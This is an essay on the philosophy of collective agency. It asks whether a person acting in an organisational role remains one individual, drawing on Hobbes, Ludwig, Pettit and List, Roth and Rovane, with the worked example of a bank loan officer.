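# Whether people stop being individuals when they act for an organisation

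## What it means to act for an organisation

Adults do much of their daily work on behalf of an organisation, such as a bank, a court, an army or a school. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how this affects the person who acts. Some think it changes only who bears the consequences, while others think a person acting in an official role is not quite the same individual they were at home. The dispute affects practical questions, such as who pays a debt and who deserves blame for a wrong, as well as the question of what makes someone one person.

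Suppose a man who wants to open a bakery applies to a bank for a loan. The loan officer likes his plan and would lend him the money if it were hers. But the bank's rules require two years of accounts and he has one, so she refuses. Is the refusal her act, the bank's or both? And does she remain a separate individual when she refuses?

An organisation here means a group with offices and decision rules that stays the same group when its members change. The bank fits this definition, unlike the queue at its counter. A role is a position in the organisation, such as loan officer, with tasks, powers and duties that pass to whoever fills it next. The loan officer is also the bank's representative, because her refusal, made within that role, counts as the bank's. Many people have a role without being representatives. The man who cleans the branch at night, for example, has tasks and duties but doesn't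 make promises or turn anyone down in the bank's name.

When the officer lends her brother fifty pounds at the weekend, she acts as a natural person, meaning a human being considered apart from any role. At work she acts in a capacity, meaning as the holder of a role. Attribution means treating an act as the act of a particular person or organisation. Philosophers use the term proxy agency for cases where one person's act counts as the act of someone else or of a group.

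### Four things she might lose

To say that the officer "ceases to be an individual" at her desk could mean any of the following:

- She is no longer the author of the act. The refusal is the bank's and not hers.
- The reasoning behind the act is no longer hers.
- She no longer answers for the act. Blame, debts and complaints go to the bank.
- She is no longer a separate subject of experience, a being with conscious experiences of its own.

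Each of these can hold without the others. Suppose a bank gives a senior officer discretion over small loans, meaning that her role leaves those choices to her. She reads an applicant's accounts, weighs them using her own judgement and refuses the loan. Although all the reasoning was hers, the letter the applicant receives is still the bank's refusal. Now suppose she is deciding whether to lend her own money to her brother, and she uses the bank's scoring sheet because she trusts it more than herself. She has borrowed the bank's reasoning, but nobody would call the result the bank's decision.

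Being answerable for an act is also different from doing it or reasoning about whether to do it. A guarantor is answerable for a debt that someone else ran up. A cashier who opens a safe at gunpoint does open it, and may reason quite well about whether to, but no sensible employer would make her repay the money.

The claim about experience is by far the strangest, and the other three give it very little support. If the officer feels bad about the baker, the feeling is hers, and if her colleagues feel bad too, each of them has a separate feeling. This would be true even if the bank were the only author of the refusal, a rulebook had supplied all the reasoning and the bank alone had to answer for the result. Losing experience doesn't bring the other losses with it either, since a woman under general anaesthetic still owes her mortgage during the hour in which she has no experiences.

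So "she is not acting as an individual" may be true only of authorship. Some people who disagree on this subject are probably thinking of different things that a person could lose by acting for an organisation.

### Hobbes on persons and authority

The best-known theory of authorship comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, the sixteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) set out to explain how one man's words can count as another's. The historian Quentin Skinner (2007) notes in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* that the chapter has no counterpart in the earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory.

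Hobbes's definition of a person starts from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask or disguise. For him, a person is anyone who speaks or acts, whether in his own name or in another's. A speaker is a natural person when his words count as his own, and a "feigned or artificial" one when they count as somebody else's. This sense of "natural person" is narrower than the everyday one given above. According to *Leviathan Inc* (2021), Hobbes's earlier books used the term for human individuals as opposed to corporations, and he used it for an individual acting in his own name only from *Leviathan* onwards.

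In that later vocabulary the loan officer is not a natural person while she refuses the baker, and she becomes one again when she rings her brother. All that has changed is whose name she speaks in. For Hobbes, one individual can bear several persons without being divided. He was fond of a line in which Cicero, the Roman orator, claims to bear three persons at once, his own, his adversary's and the judge's. Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, quotes Hobbes's later gloss on the line, which says that Cicero was one man and one thinking substance, who pleaded for himself, then for the other side, and then gave the sentence.

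Authorisation makes the words count as someone else's, and Hobbes models it on property. Just as an owner has a right to his goods, a man may have a right to do an act, and he can license another to do it for him. The one who gives the licence is the author, and the one who uses it is the actor. A contract made by the actor binds the author as if the author had made it himself, but only within the limits of the commission. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the contract binds the actor alone. Anyone who deals with a representative without finding out what his authority covers does so at his own risk.

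The idea seems to have come from Roman law. Skinner traces it to rules that required owners of ships and shops to stand by the actions of the captains and managers they appointed. He also identifies a second duty for the author, who, having handed over the right to act, must not interfere when the representative uses it.

A bank cannot itself sign a commission for someone to act on its behalf. Hobbes recognised this problem. He says that a master or overseer can speak for a hospital or a bridge, but the hospital or bridge cannot be an author, so the authority has to come from its owners or governors, and there has to be a state. A crowd of people is different because each member can consent. The members become one person when a single representative speaks for all of them. Their unity lies in the representative, so without him they are only many people again.

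Hobbes applied this to trading companies and similar bodies in a later chapter, *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*. Anything a sole representative does within the body's charter and the law is the act of every member, while anything he does beyond them is his alone. If the representative is an assembly and it votes for something the charter does not allow, the decision is the act of only the members who voted for it. Hobbes advises dissenters to put their protest on record, since otherwise they may be held responsible for crimes that other men committed. On this scheme, the officer speaks for the bank when she turns down the baker under the two-year rule. If she turns him down over an old family quarrel, and nothing in the rules warrants it, she speaks only for herself, even if she writes on the bank's notepaper.

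Employment alone does not put someone in a representative capacity, however. Hobbes's examples in *Of the Publique Ministers of Soveraign Power* show that representation also requires public business and an audience. An ambassador whom a prince sends only to offer congratulations or condolences is a private person, because the business belongs to the prince as a man and not as a ruler. A spy has public authority and public business, but Hobbes still calls him only a "private minister", because the people around him do not see him as representing anyone but himself. A common soldier fights for the state but does not represent it, because there is nobody for him to represent it to.

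### What Hobbes leaves open about the actor

All this is fairly precise about who has to pay. It is much less precise about the human being who does the acting.

Hobbes wavers over whether the artificial person is the representative or the party represented. Skinner points out that the grammar of the definition suggests the party represented, while the flow of the sentence and a remark soon after it suggest the representative. In his later writings, Hobbes settled on the party represented. Sean Fleming, in *The two faces of personhood*, thinks that both senses are present, so an estate agent is a person in one sense and her client is a person in the other. If the artificial person is the party represented, the theory of artificial persons describes the bank, and the loan officer is just a woman talking on its behalf.

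Another question is whether the act remains the officer's. Hobbes mentions a master who orders his servant to give money to a stranger, and attributes the payment to the master. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the master did not act; the servant acted for him. Skinner answers that Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the payment counts as the master's because the master must take responsibility for it, whoever handed over the money. This seems a good defence, but if authorship means only having to answer for an act, then the bank can be the author of the refusal even though the officer was the one who refused.

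Hobbes gives two answers, which are hard to reconcile, on whether someone who acts on another's authority is to blame for the act. In the chapter on persons, he considers an actor who has covenanted to obey and whose author commands something against the law of nature, by which Hobbes means the moral rules that hold even where there is no state. The author breaks that law and the actor does not, because the action "is not his". But in *Of Crimes, Excuses, and Extenuations* he says that authority excuses the actor only against the author, who cannot reasonably complain of his own deed. If the deed injures a third person, both are criminals. Only a command from the sovereign excuses the actor completely. The passages conflict less directly if we take into account that the first concerns natural law and the second concerns crimes under the law of a state. Even so, a clerk who did wrong on orders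 could find support in Hobbes both for excusing her and for blaming her.

Hobbes says almost nothing about how the actor reasons. Pitkin (1964), in *Hobbes's Concept of Representation*, sums up his representative as someone who freely exercises a right while the person represented is bound and responsible, and she finds this an incomplete account of what representing means. It fits a king better than an employee with a rulebook. Still, no rulebook covers everything. In the second part of *Leviathan*, *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes writes that no state can regulate all that people do and say, so they always keep some liberty in matters the laws don't cover. Skinner illustrates this with a servant whose master tells him to walk to a neighbour's house with a message, but who decides to run. The servant is apparently an artificial person in going to the house but a natural person in choosing to run.

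The loan officer's refusal can be divided in the same way. The rule requires her to say no, but she chooses whether to telephone the baker or post him a form letter, and whether to mention a rival lender that accepts one year of accounts. Hobbes does not say whose reasoning lies behind the part that the rule determines, and much of the later argument is about that question.

### How much of her, and how freely

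People often confuse two further questions about the officer. One is how much of her the role covers, whether only her working hours or also her habits, opinions and idea of who she is. The other is whether she is free to refuse the role's demands or to leave the role (exit).

How freely someone takes on a role, how much it shapes her life and mind, and how much of her standing it takes up can vary independently. A court can compel a juror to listen for a week and then vote, but the role hardly affects the rest of her life. A nun may have taken her vows freely and be free to give them up, yet her role determines when she wakes, what she wears and much of what she thinks about. A role can also take up much of a person's standing without shaping her mind. On Skinner's reading of Hobbes, the master of a household could speak in the name of everyone in it, so for many purposes his servants did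 not count as natural persons. Roughly a fifth of sane adult men in Hobbes's England were servants.

Being free to refuse an order is also different from being free to leave. Odzuck (2024), in *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile*, sets out a well-known difficulty in *Leviathan*. Subjects authorise everything that their sovereign does, and they may not cast him off. Yet Hobbes also says that a subject may, without injustice, disobey an order to kill himself or to go without food. Critics since Hobbes's own day have seen a contradiction here, while Odzuck argues that the two doctrines are consistent. Either way, a person who has authorised a command is not always bound to carry it out. Hobbes's subject may refuse certain orders but may not leave. The loan officer is in nearly the opposite position, since she can resign whenever she likes but cannot stay in her job and lend to the baker.

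Answers to the main question fall into three broad kinds. On the first, a loan officer remains a whole individual and only speaks for the bank, even if the bank is also a group agent with its own aims and judgments. On the second, she divides into an officer and a private woman, who weigh different beliefs and values within one human life. The philosopher Carol Rovane calls this rational fragmentation. On the third, she was never much of an individual apart from her roles, because being a loan officer, a sister, a citizen and so on is most of what has made her who she is.

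## The view that the representative remains a whole individual

The simplest answer is that the loan officer is the same individual before, during and after she refuses the baker. Saying that she refused the baker "for the bank" only identifies the rules that gave her words their effect. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether the bank can also act. Some think that only people act, so anything we say the bank did consists of things people did. Others think that the bank is a group agent and that the people in it are still natural persons.

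Either way, they have to answer a question that Hobbes left open. The officer would have lent to the baker, but the two-year rule forbade it, so whose reasoning led to the refusal?

### Why "we" need not name an agent

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *The Ontology of Collective Action* that only people act, and he starts from grammar. In "I built a boat", "I" refers to the builder. "We built a boat" has the same form, so "we" can seem to refer to a larger builder made up of several people.

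But the second sentence has two meanings. Perhaps each of us built a boat of his own, or perhaps we built one between us. Nobody would look for a group agent on the first reading, since all it needs is several people and several boats. Ludwig argues that the second reading needs nothing more. He treats a sentence about an action as a claim that an event took place and that someone was its agent. Leaving out the tense, and a clause that excludes outside help, the two readings are:

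- Separately: (∀x among us)(∃e)(x is an agent of e, and e is a building of a boat)
- Together: (∃e)(∀x among us)(x is an agent of e, and e is a building of a boat)

The first line means that for each of us there was a boat-building that he did. The second means that there was a single boat-building that each of us had a hand in. The lines differ in the order of "each of us" and "there was an event", but in both, only individual people are agents.

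Ludwig imagines a group who set out to build a tree house but use the wrong plans and build a boat instead. A group can therefore do something that neither its members nor anyone else intended.

Organisations are a harder case because their members change. In 1954 the United States Supreme Court reversed its own 1896 ruling that racial segregation was constitutional, and no judge sat on both occasions. It looks as if one long-lived agent changed its mind. Ludwig replies that a name like "the Supreme Court" works as a description that applies at a particular time. When we say that the fugitive has been recaptured, we mean the man who was a fugitive until then. "The Supreme Court" likewise picks out whoever held the seats at the time in question, and people hold those seats because others accept a settled practice for filling them. So the judges of 1954 reversed a ruling by their predecessors,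 and only the roles lasted from 1896 to 1954.

### How one woman's speaking becomes the bank's announcement

Several people built the boat, but only one person wrote to the baker, which makes the letter a case of proxy agency. The examples in Ludwig's *Proxy Agency* (2017) include a company filing for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and the United States entering into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. In *What are Group Speech Acts?*, Ludwig separates such cases from collective speech, as when a roomful of people sing "Happy Birthday" and everyone produces some of the sound.

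Suppose a bank announces that it will close its smallest branches. A spokesperson reads out a statement, and the newspapers report that the bank has spoken. On Ludwig's account, this comes about in roughly the following way:

1. The people who make up the bank accept rules that create the role of spokesperson. One rule says that when the holder of the role makes a statement on the right kind of occasion, her doing so counts as the bank's announcing it.
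2. They also accept a procedure for filling the role, and by that procedure a particular woman gets it. She now has a power that no skill or knowledge of hers could have given her, since it consists in others treating her as having it.
3. The people whom the rules entitle to settle the bank's position settle it, and they authorise her to give it out.
4. She reads the statement, meaning to speak as spokesperson, and her audience takes her that way.
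5. Under the rule in the first step, her reading the statement is the bank's announcing it.

Ludwig uses the simpler case of chess to show that a person can be the agent of an event by doing something that forms part of it. Anyone can push a small piece of wood two squares forward, but this opens a game only when the players are following the rules of chess. Similarly, a bank's announcement consists of the spokesperson's speaking together with other people's acceptance and authorisation, which give the speaking its standing. Once we have listed what they all did, there is nothing left for a further agent to do.

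Ludwig's account resembles Hobbes's, but Hobbes looked for an owner or governor who could grant a licence, whereas Ludwig relies on rules that many people continue to accept. On his account, the refusal in the baker's case is the officer's act because she wrote the letter. It is also the bank's act in the sense that, under the rules, her writing it counts as the bank's refusing. Ludwig thinks that describing the group itself as an agent is useful but not strictly true.

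Some members seem to contribute nothing to what their organisation does. Some of the bank's shareholders have never opened a letter from it, so it is hard to see how the refusal can be partly their doing. Ludwig acknowledges that organisations appear to act through small authorised groups while everyone else stands idle, but he replies that this appearance goes away once we understand what authorising someone involves. His reply is convincing for a chess club whose twelve members elected their secretary last week. It is less convincing for a large bank, where each shareholder does little more than go along with what others decide.

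A person can be the agent of something in different ways, and verbs differ in which of these they require. A man who hires an assassin has caused a death, but Ludwig notes that he has not killed anybody, because "kill" requires a more direct connection. "Refuse" and "announce" require much less, since we can do either through someone else. A shareholder who says "we turned him down" may mean only that she is one of the people whose acceptance keeps the bank's rules in force. Whether so slight a connection could ever make her blameworthy is a separate question, though it would be odd if it usually did.

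### The judges who are also the hangmen

If the officer is the same woman throughout, it may seem strange that adding the words "as a loan officer" changes so much. The linguist Fred Landman devised a puzzle about this. Suppose that in some town the judges are the hangmen, meaning that the same people do both jobs, and that the judges are on strike. It does not follow that the hangmen are on strike, since they may still be carrying out hangings.

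Yet if the judges are the same people as the hangmen, anything true of the judges should be true of the hangmen. This principle, called Leibniz's Law, is about as secure as any in logic. One way to save it is to say that the town contains two sets of people, the judges and the hangmen, who share the same bodies. Anyone who thinks that a role creates a second person might welcome that view.

Cases like this are common. Loets (2020), in *Identity and Identities*, describes a man who is corrupt as a judge but not as the referee of a football club. Another of Loets's examples is closer to the loan officer because it concerns official acts. Bill votes as a member of the faculty but abstains as its chair, and everyone at the meeting would still think of him as one person.

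The inference about the strike fails even if everyone in Landman's town knows who the hangmen are, so the puzzle doesn't come from ignorance either. This makes it different from the case of Hesperus and Phosphorus. Someone who hasn't learnt that both are the planet Venus may believe that Hesperus is bright and that Phosphorus is not, and we can explain this by saying that what he believes about the planet depends on how he thinks of it.

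Loets sorts the possible explanations into three families. In the first, "John as a judge" names a special object, closely related to John but distinct from him, and this object is corrupt. In the second, the phrase relates events or states in John's life to one another. In the third, which Loets favours, there is only John, and the phrase changes the property that we ascribe to him. *Qua Qualification* develops this third idea. ("Qua" is a Latin word that philosophers use to mean "as" or "in the capacity of".) It argues that such phrases ascribe relational properties to ordinary individuals, and that we can explain how they work without any unusual theory of what an individual is.

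Strikes fit this approach very well. To strike is to withhold the work of a particular job, so "the judges are on strike" means that certain people are refusing to judge, and "the hangmen are on strike" would mean that they are refusing to hang anyone. The same people can do one and not the other, just as a boy can be taller than his sister and shorter than his brother. The judges and the hangmen can therefore be the same people without violating Leibniz's Law or adding to the number of people.

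The loan officer can therefore refuse as an officer a loan she would grant as a private woman, and both facts can be about one person. This removes an argument for counting her as two people that might otherwise look quite strong. It doesn't prove that she is only one, because the grammar of "as" would also be compatible with there being two of her if there were other grounds for thinking so, say in the way she makes decisions.

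### A company's own reasons

Defenders of the second version accept most of this but think it leaves something out. A bank seems to have policies and to act for reasons that may not be anyone's private reasons. The American philosopher Peter French, whom Ludwig lists among his opponents, argued from this that companies are agents in their own right.

French argued that a company has a "corporate internal decision structure". One part is the organisation chart, which sets out who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other part is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some of these rules are about procedure, for example that a majority of directors must vote for a proposal at a properly called meeting. Others are about policy and require the decision to fit the company's established aims. The structure turns people's reports, votes and signatures into a corporate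 decision made for corporate reasons.

Suppose three directors vote to buy a rival firm. One hopes to run it, another owes its chairman a favour, and the third has another appointment and wants the meeting to end. None of these motives is the company's reason for buying the firm. If the company has a policy of expanding in that market, and the proposal passed because it fitted that policy, the company's reason is expansion. French holds that a single event can be both three people raising their hands and a company deciding to expand, and that the company's decision structure entitles us to describe it the second way.

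The same is true of the baker. The bank refused him in order to limit its losses on new businesses. That reason explains hundreds of refusals by officers who have never met, some of whom think the rule is sensible and some of whom have never thought about it. It would still explain the bank's refusals if all the staff were replaced.

This is a good description of how companies work, but someone who agrees with Ludwig could accept all of it. On his view, people make and follow the charts and recognition rules, which sort people's acts into those that count as the company's and those that don't. A sceptic can still ask why anything beyond the people who wrote the policy and the people who apply it should be thought to have its own reasons. To persuade the sceptic, French's side needs a case in which the group's view cannot be inferred from its members' views.

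### A judgment that nobody holds

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives an example. Employees who jointly own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the answer depends on whether the danger is serious, whether the protection would work and whether they could bear the loss of pay. Anyone who says yes to all three should favour the sacrifice, and anyone who says no to even one should oppose it. For simplicity, there are three workers, whose opinions are as follows.

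| | Is the danger serious? | Would the protection work? | Is the loss bearable? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker doubts one of the three premises and so, reasoning correctly, rejects the sacrifice. But they doubt different premises, so each premise has a two-to-one majority in its favour. The workers would therefore unanimously reject the sacrifice if they voted on it directly, but the answer would be yes if the chair took a vote on each premise and derived the conclusion from the results.

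Lawyers noticed the problem first. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described three-judge courts in which one majority found that the defendant had caused the harm and a different majority found that he had owed the victim a duty of care, but only one judge found both and therefore held him liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that reasons from shared considerations to a conclusion.

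Pettit rejects the response that groups should vote only on conclusions and leave their premises unstated, because past decisions become premises anyway. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to increase its other spending. A majority may well be in favour, and each member may have held consistent views all year. But if the party follows the September majority, it can't keep all three commitments without borrowing, and voters will ridicule it. Sooner or later, a group's recorded judgments will imply an answer to a new question, and that answer may differ from the one its members would now give.

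The group could require unanimity, but then it would hardly ever decide anything. Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved that no other method of counting avoids the trouble if it meets three modest-looking conditions: it can handle every consistent combination of members' opinions, it gives each member equal weight, and it uses the same test on every proposition to turn members' votes into a group verdict. If the propositions include at least two independent premises and a conclusion that depends on both, no such method always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments. The group therefore has to relax one of these requirements, and it usually does so by no longer voting separately on the conclusion.

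The group could also avoid the strange result by going back and dropping a premise. Suppose the workers reject the sacrifice and then, for consistency, withdraw their finding that the danger is serious. The group's four answers are now no, yes, yes and no, the same as worker B's. If they instead withdraw the finding that the protection would work, the group's answers match A's, and if they withdraw the finding that the loss is bearable, they match C's. In this example, then, a group that always gave up a premise would always end up with the same answers as one of its members.

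So the table alone does not show that a group must ever hold a judgment that none of its members holds. Pettit needs his further argument that a group cannot always go back on what it said earlier, because outsiders and its own members rely on its word. An organisation that rewrote its record whenever a new vote went the other way would have virtually no commitments, and nobody could take it seriously as pursuing a purpose. It must therefore settle some questions by following its record. When it does so and opinion is divided as in the table, it reaches a conclusion that every member rejects.

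It is unclear how often this happens. Pettit admits that the workplace case is stylised, and unanimous rejection is an extreme outcome. But the milder version must be very common. A credit committee might have written the bank's two-year rule after three separate votes, on how often new businesses fail, on whether accounts predict failure and on how many customers the bank could afford to turn away. Perhaps no one on the committee would have chosen the rule. In that case, the reasoning behind the officer's refusal does not belong to her or to any other single person.

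### What the group adds to its members

Pettit concludes that groups of this kind are agents in their own right. He starts from a widely held view that having beliefs and aims requires a certain rational unity, meaning that the agent keeps its beliefs, values and choices consistent. If it believes one thing and learns that a second follows, it either accepts the second or gives up one of the beliefs that led to it. The workers' group does this, at least on the subjects it was set up to deal with.

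According to Pettit, a person is someone others can hold to rational unity, which a dog also has to some degree. She states her views as her own, and if they clash she has to revise them or offer an excuse. He thinks that organisations pass this test as well, unlike the public as it appears in an opinion poll. A party that demanded lower taxes, more spending on defence and more spending on everything else would have to explain itself. A poll may find that the public wants all three, but we can't reasonably accuse the public of contradicting itself, since every respondent may have a consistent view.

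This conflicts with an older account by Anthony Quinton, who said that ascribing an attitude to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to all or most of its members. On his account, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that most workers are. In Pettit's example, the chair can truthfully announce that the group intends to give up its pay rise before any member intends it. The members form matching intentions only afterwards, because the group has decided.

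Pettit denies that the group is a kind of spirit existing apart from the workers, and the table shows why he can. If the three workers were copied exactly, including their opinions on the premises and their readiness to accept whatever follows from the majority's premises, the copied group would also decide to give up the rise. Nothing else could change the decision. Philosophers say that the group's judgments supervene on facts about the members, which means that the judgments cannot vary unless those facts do.

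The group's judgment depends on what the members think about the premises and on how they have agreed to combine their answers, but not on what they think about the conclusion. If C comes to think that the danger is slight, the majority on the first premise flips and the group decides to keep the rise. The group also keeps the rise if the members change their minds only about the method, and all three now prefer to vote directly on the conclusion. In the same way, the total on a restaurant bill depends entirely on the prices of the dishes, although no single dish may cost that much.

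Pettit acknowledges that the group has no perception, memory or sentience of its own. It forms judgements only on matters that bear on its purpose, and it has to work out laboriously what a human being sees at once. He calls organisations persons "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". On this view the bank can refuse the baker for reasons of its own, but of the two, only the loan officer has experiences and could feel sorry about the refusal.

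### One head and two claims on it

If the bank is a person even in this limited sense, there can be cases where the officer would lend and the bank would not. Pettit considers three possible accounts of what happens in her mind in such cases. The bank might take over her mind, as demons were once supposed to possess people, an idea he dismisses as crazy. She and the bank might debate inside her as equals until they agree, a view he finds in Rovane's work. Or the natural person might always come first, so that she decides whether to act for herself or to stand aside and act for the bank.

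Pettit chooses the last of these and gives two reasons. The first is that people generally control whether they join or leave organisations, and that others go on treating them as the individuals they are. Colleagues ask Jones to do what the company needs, then congratulate Jones for doing it. If members take no part in decisions but could object or leave, Pettit counts their not doing so as a kind of endorsement.

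The second reason concerns conflicts that argument can't settle. Suppose one person wants a job for her daughter, another wants it for his son, and neither is making a mistake. They can't reason their way to agreement, so they compete for the job or toss a coin. If the bank and the woman were really two persons, they would sometimes reach this point, and then they would have to compete for control of her hand as it moved towards the keyboard. Pettit thinks we can't make sense of this.

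Someone who thinks the representative is two persons could reply that people often do feel torn in roughly this way. But the woman who feels torn is one person. She has reasons both for helping the baker and for keeping to the rule, and she has to live with whichever she chooses.

### Carrying out a decision that is not one's own

Pettit's picture of a natural person who decides whether to stand aside faces a problem when somebody has to carry out the group's decision. Abraham Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, asks what that person is doing. Suppose, for example, that worker A keeps the payroll. A thinks the protection is useless and voted accordingly, but the chair has announced that the group will give up its rise, so A has to enter the lower figure.

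First, A seems to be acting against A's own judgment, and Roth argues that this matters more for Pettit's view than one might expect. A social scientist who explains events by treating firms as agents needn't care whether the employees are being reasonable. But an argument based on such explanations is only as strong as the social theory behind it, and some rival theories mention only individuals. Pettit seems to rely more on the idea that people who share a purpose will see for themselves that their group has to be consistent, so this idea has to make sense from A's point of view.

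A may want the firm to stick to its decisions, and may therefore intend to do whatever the agreed procedure produces. A then has an intention that fits the group's decision rather well. This narrows the gap between the group and its members, and that gap was Pettit's main evidence that the group has a mind of its own.

Roth also objects that the freedom Pettit gives to the natural person seems to take away the group's ability to intend. If you decide on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday, you may still wonder on Saturday which path to take, but you don't ask yourself whether to go unless something has changed, such as your having broken a leg. If you regularly did, it would be doubtful whether you had formed an intention on Tuesday. Similarly, if the group has decided to give up its rise but it is still up to A whether to act for the group, then the matter is still open and the group had not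 really settled anything.

Roth considers two ways to avoid this problem and rejects both. The first is to say that it doesn't matter what A does, because if A won't enter the figure, someone else will. But sometimes there is no one else, and even when there is, someone has to find and instruct the replacement, which raises the same question about that person. The second is to say that the group intends to give up the rise so long as it can safely predict that a member will see to it. Roth objects that predictions and intentions fail in different ways. Suppose a university department resolves to ask its chair to reconsider an appointment, and the colleague who was to tell the chair forgets. It would be natural to say that the department failed to follow through. If its resolution had been just a prediction, the department would only have been wrong about the future.

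Roth himself proposes that A can act *directly* on the group's decision. A treats it as settled, as you treat your Tuesday decision on Saturday morning, and simply does the payroll. If the group's decision conflicts with one of A's own plans, A has to reconsider, as people do when two of their own plans conflict. Roth presents this as a sketch. It requires the group to have some authority over what A does, but he does not try to show where that authority would come from. He also says he is not yet convinced that groups have minds.

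All this is compatible with the view that only people act. On that view, the group never had an intention that its members lacked. A is carrying out A's own intention to do what the agreed procedure produces, and A's reason for having it may be loyalty or simply the wage. Ludwig's side would expect the observation that causes trouble for Pettit. The conclusion that nobody accepted is like the boat built by the people who were trying to build a tree house, since none of them had that result in mind either. Johannes Himmelreich has used the discursive dilemma as a counterexample to this kind of analysis, and Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, replies that the example works only against a simplified version of it.

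A drawback of this view is that "the group judged that the danger was serious" becomes shorthand for a longer account of votes and procedures. When a party contradicts itself, the fault must lie with the members who failed to check its earlier promises, even though each of them voted consistently. Both implications seem tolerable, and quite possibly true, but people who want to know what a large bank will do next will probably still ask what the bank is trying to achieve.

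Pettit's best reply is to distinguish being able to reopen a question from treating it as open. Being able to stay in bed on Saturday morning doesn't show that you had no intention on Tuesday. Likewise, A can refuse to touch the payroll, or resign, and the natural person has priority in that sense. But on an ordinary day A does not consider whether to serve the group, so the group's decision settles what happens. Pettit would have to give up the suggestion that the natural person decides each time whether to stand aside, but he would keep what he most needs. The reply also fits Roth's proposal quite well.

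The comparison with cycling fails in one respect. If you discover on Saturday that your plan rested on a false belief, you have a good reason to drop it. A has believed from the beginning that the group's plan rests on a false belief, that the protection would work. So if the decision is to bind A, it has to bind even someone who thinks it mistaken, as a referee's decision binds the players. The loan officer is in this position whenever the two-year rule makes her refuse someone she would have trusted. If she has her own reasons for following a rule she thinks wrong in the particular case, such as her promise to her employer or fairness to the applicants she refused last week, it is easy to see her as one whole person doing her job. If she gives weight to the bank's verdict without any such reason, it is harder to say that the refusal came from all of her.

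## The view that members lose part or all of their individuality

Pettit's account assumes that there is one woman at the desk, who can either act for herself or stand aside and act for the bank. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, rejects this assumption. She agrees with Pettit and his co-author Christian List that a group can be an agent, but argues that they can't also hold that every member remains a whole individual. She thinks that when people reason together as one agent, some of the thinking in each person's head belongs to the group. Each person keeps the rest, which makes up a point of view somewhat smaller than a human being's.

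She concludes that there are no natural persons. She accepts that human beings exist, but denies that each is by nature a single agent and remains one whatever groups they join, which is what Pettit and List mean by the phrase.

### An agent wherever there is a commitment to unity

Suppose a woman is wondering whether to take a job in another city. The pay is better there but the rents are higher, she likes living near her mother, and she has promised her son that he can finish at his school. If she is sensible, she will try to work out what would be best given all of these considerations. Rovane calls the result an all-things-considered judgment. To reach one, a person has to remove contradictions among her beliefs, decide which of her values matter more, find out what her options are, and work out what her beliefs and values together imply about those options.

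Hardly anyone does this thoroughly. But Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, requires only that an agent be committed to doing it, which is different from tending to do it. Unlike someone who tends to be consistent, someone committed to consistency may fail quite often, but when she notices a contradiction in herself, she counts it as a mistake and thinks she ought to correct it. An agent also has to order its preferences so that they don't run in a circle.

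The judgment covers only the agent's own beliefs and values. The woman's neighbour may be sure that the other city is dangerous, but she is rationally required to weigh this only if she believes it too or cares what he thinks. If she starts to reason from the danger, she has made the belief her own. So an agent's own thoughts are exactly the ones it has to weigh together, and they make up its deliberative point of view.

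From here the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An individual agent has a commitment to rational unity among its own beliefs, values and choices.
2. The reverse is also true. Wherever there is a commitment to rational unity among some set of thoughts, there is an individual agent, and the thoughts are that agent's.
3. Such a commitment can take in thoughts that occur in several human lives. When it does, the group is an agent.
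4. The thoughts that belong to the group's deliberation are then not the member's own, even though they occur in her head.
5. The member usually has other projects as well, and she reasons about them from the thoughts that remain. Her remaining point of view is therefore smaller than a whole human life.

Many people would object to the second step because they think an agent must be more than a set of thoughts with the right commitment, such as a soul, a self or a living creature of a certain kind. Rovane replies that nothing more is needed. She argues that a soul could be a deliberating agent only if it had thoughts, including some recognition of which ones it should weigh together, and that once we have thoughts like that, we already have an agent.

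She defends the third step by describing how human beings become agents. A baby is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a "wanton", a creature that acts on its momentary desires without caring which ones they are. A child starts to deliberate when she takes up a project that lasts longer than an impulse, such as building something, learning to dance or saving money for something she wants. The child then has a reason to ask whether what she feels like doing now fits with what she did yesterday and means to do tomorrow. The points of view that arise in this way are short-lived at first. Only much larger projects, such as a career or a family, give anyone a reason to deliberate as one agent over a whole lifetime.

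If projects create unity, how far the unity extends should depend on the project. Some projects need several people to think as one, while others need only part of one person. Rovane describes a girl who lives in a very traditional immigrant home in New York and attends an elite public high school. She may deliberate from one point of view at home and a separate one at school. Holding many of the same beliefs in both places doesn't show that she has a single point of view, because most pairs of people who know each other also share many beliefs.

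Christine Korsgaard, whose account of agency is otherwise close to this one, thinks that a human being has to be a single agent because she has only one body to act with. The schoolgirl can't be both at the family table and at the debating club at six o'clock. Rovane answers that coordinating a body is different from achieving rational unity. After surgeons disconnect the hemispheres of people's brains, the patients soon move normally again without considering whether the effort is worthwhile, and animals that can't deliberate at all coordinate their movements very well. Being one agent over time is more like deciding to give a paper at a conference next January, remembering the decision when January comes, and treating it as a reason to go. This answer shows that having one body isn't enough for rational unity. It is less helpful in explaining the schoolgirl's situation at six o'clock, when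 somebody has to choose between the table and the club, and it's natural to think that whoever chooses is considering both.

### The Columbia department and its PhD requirements

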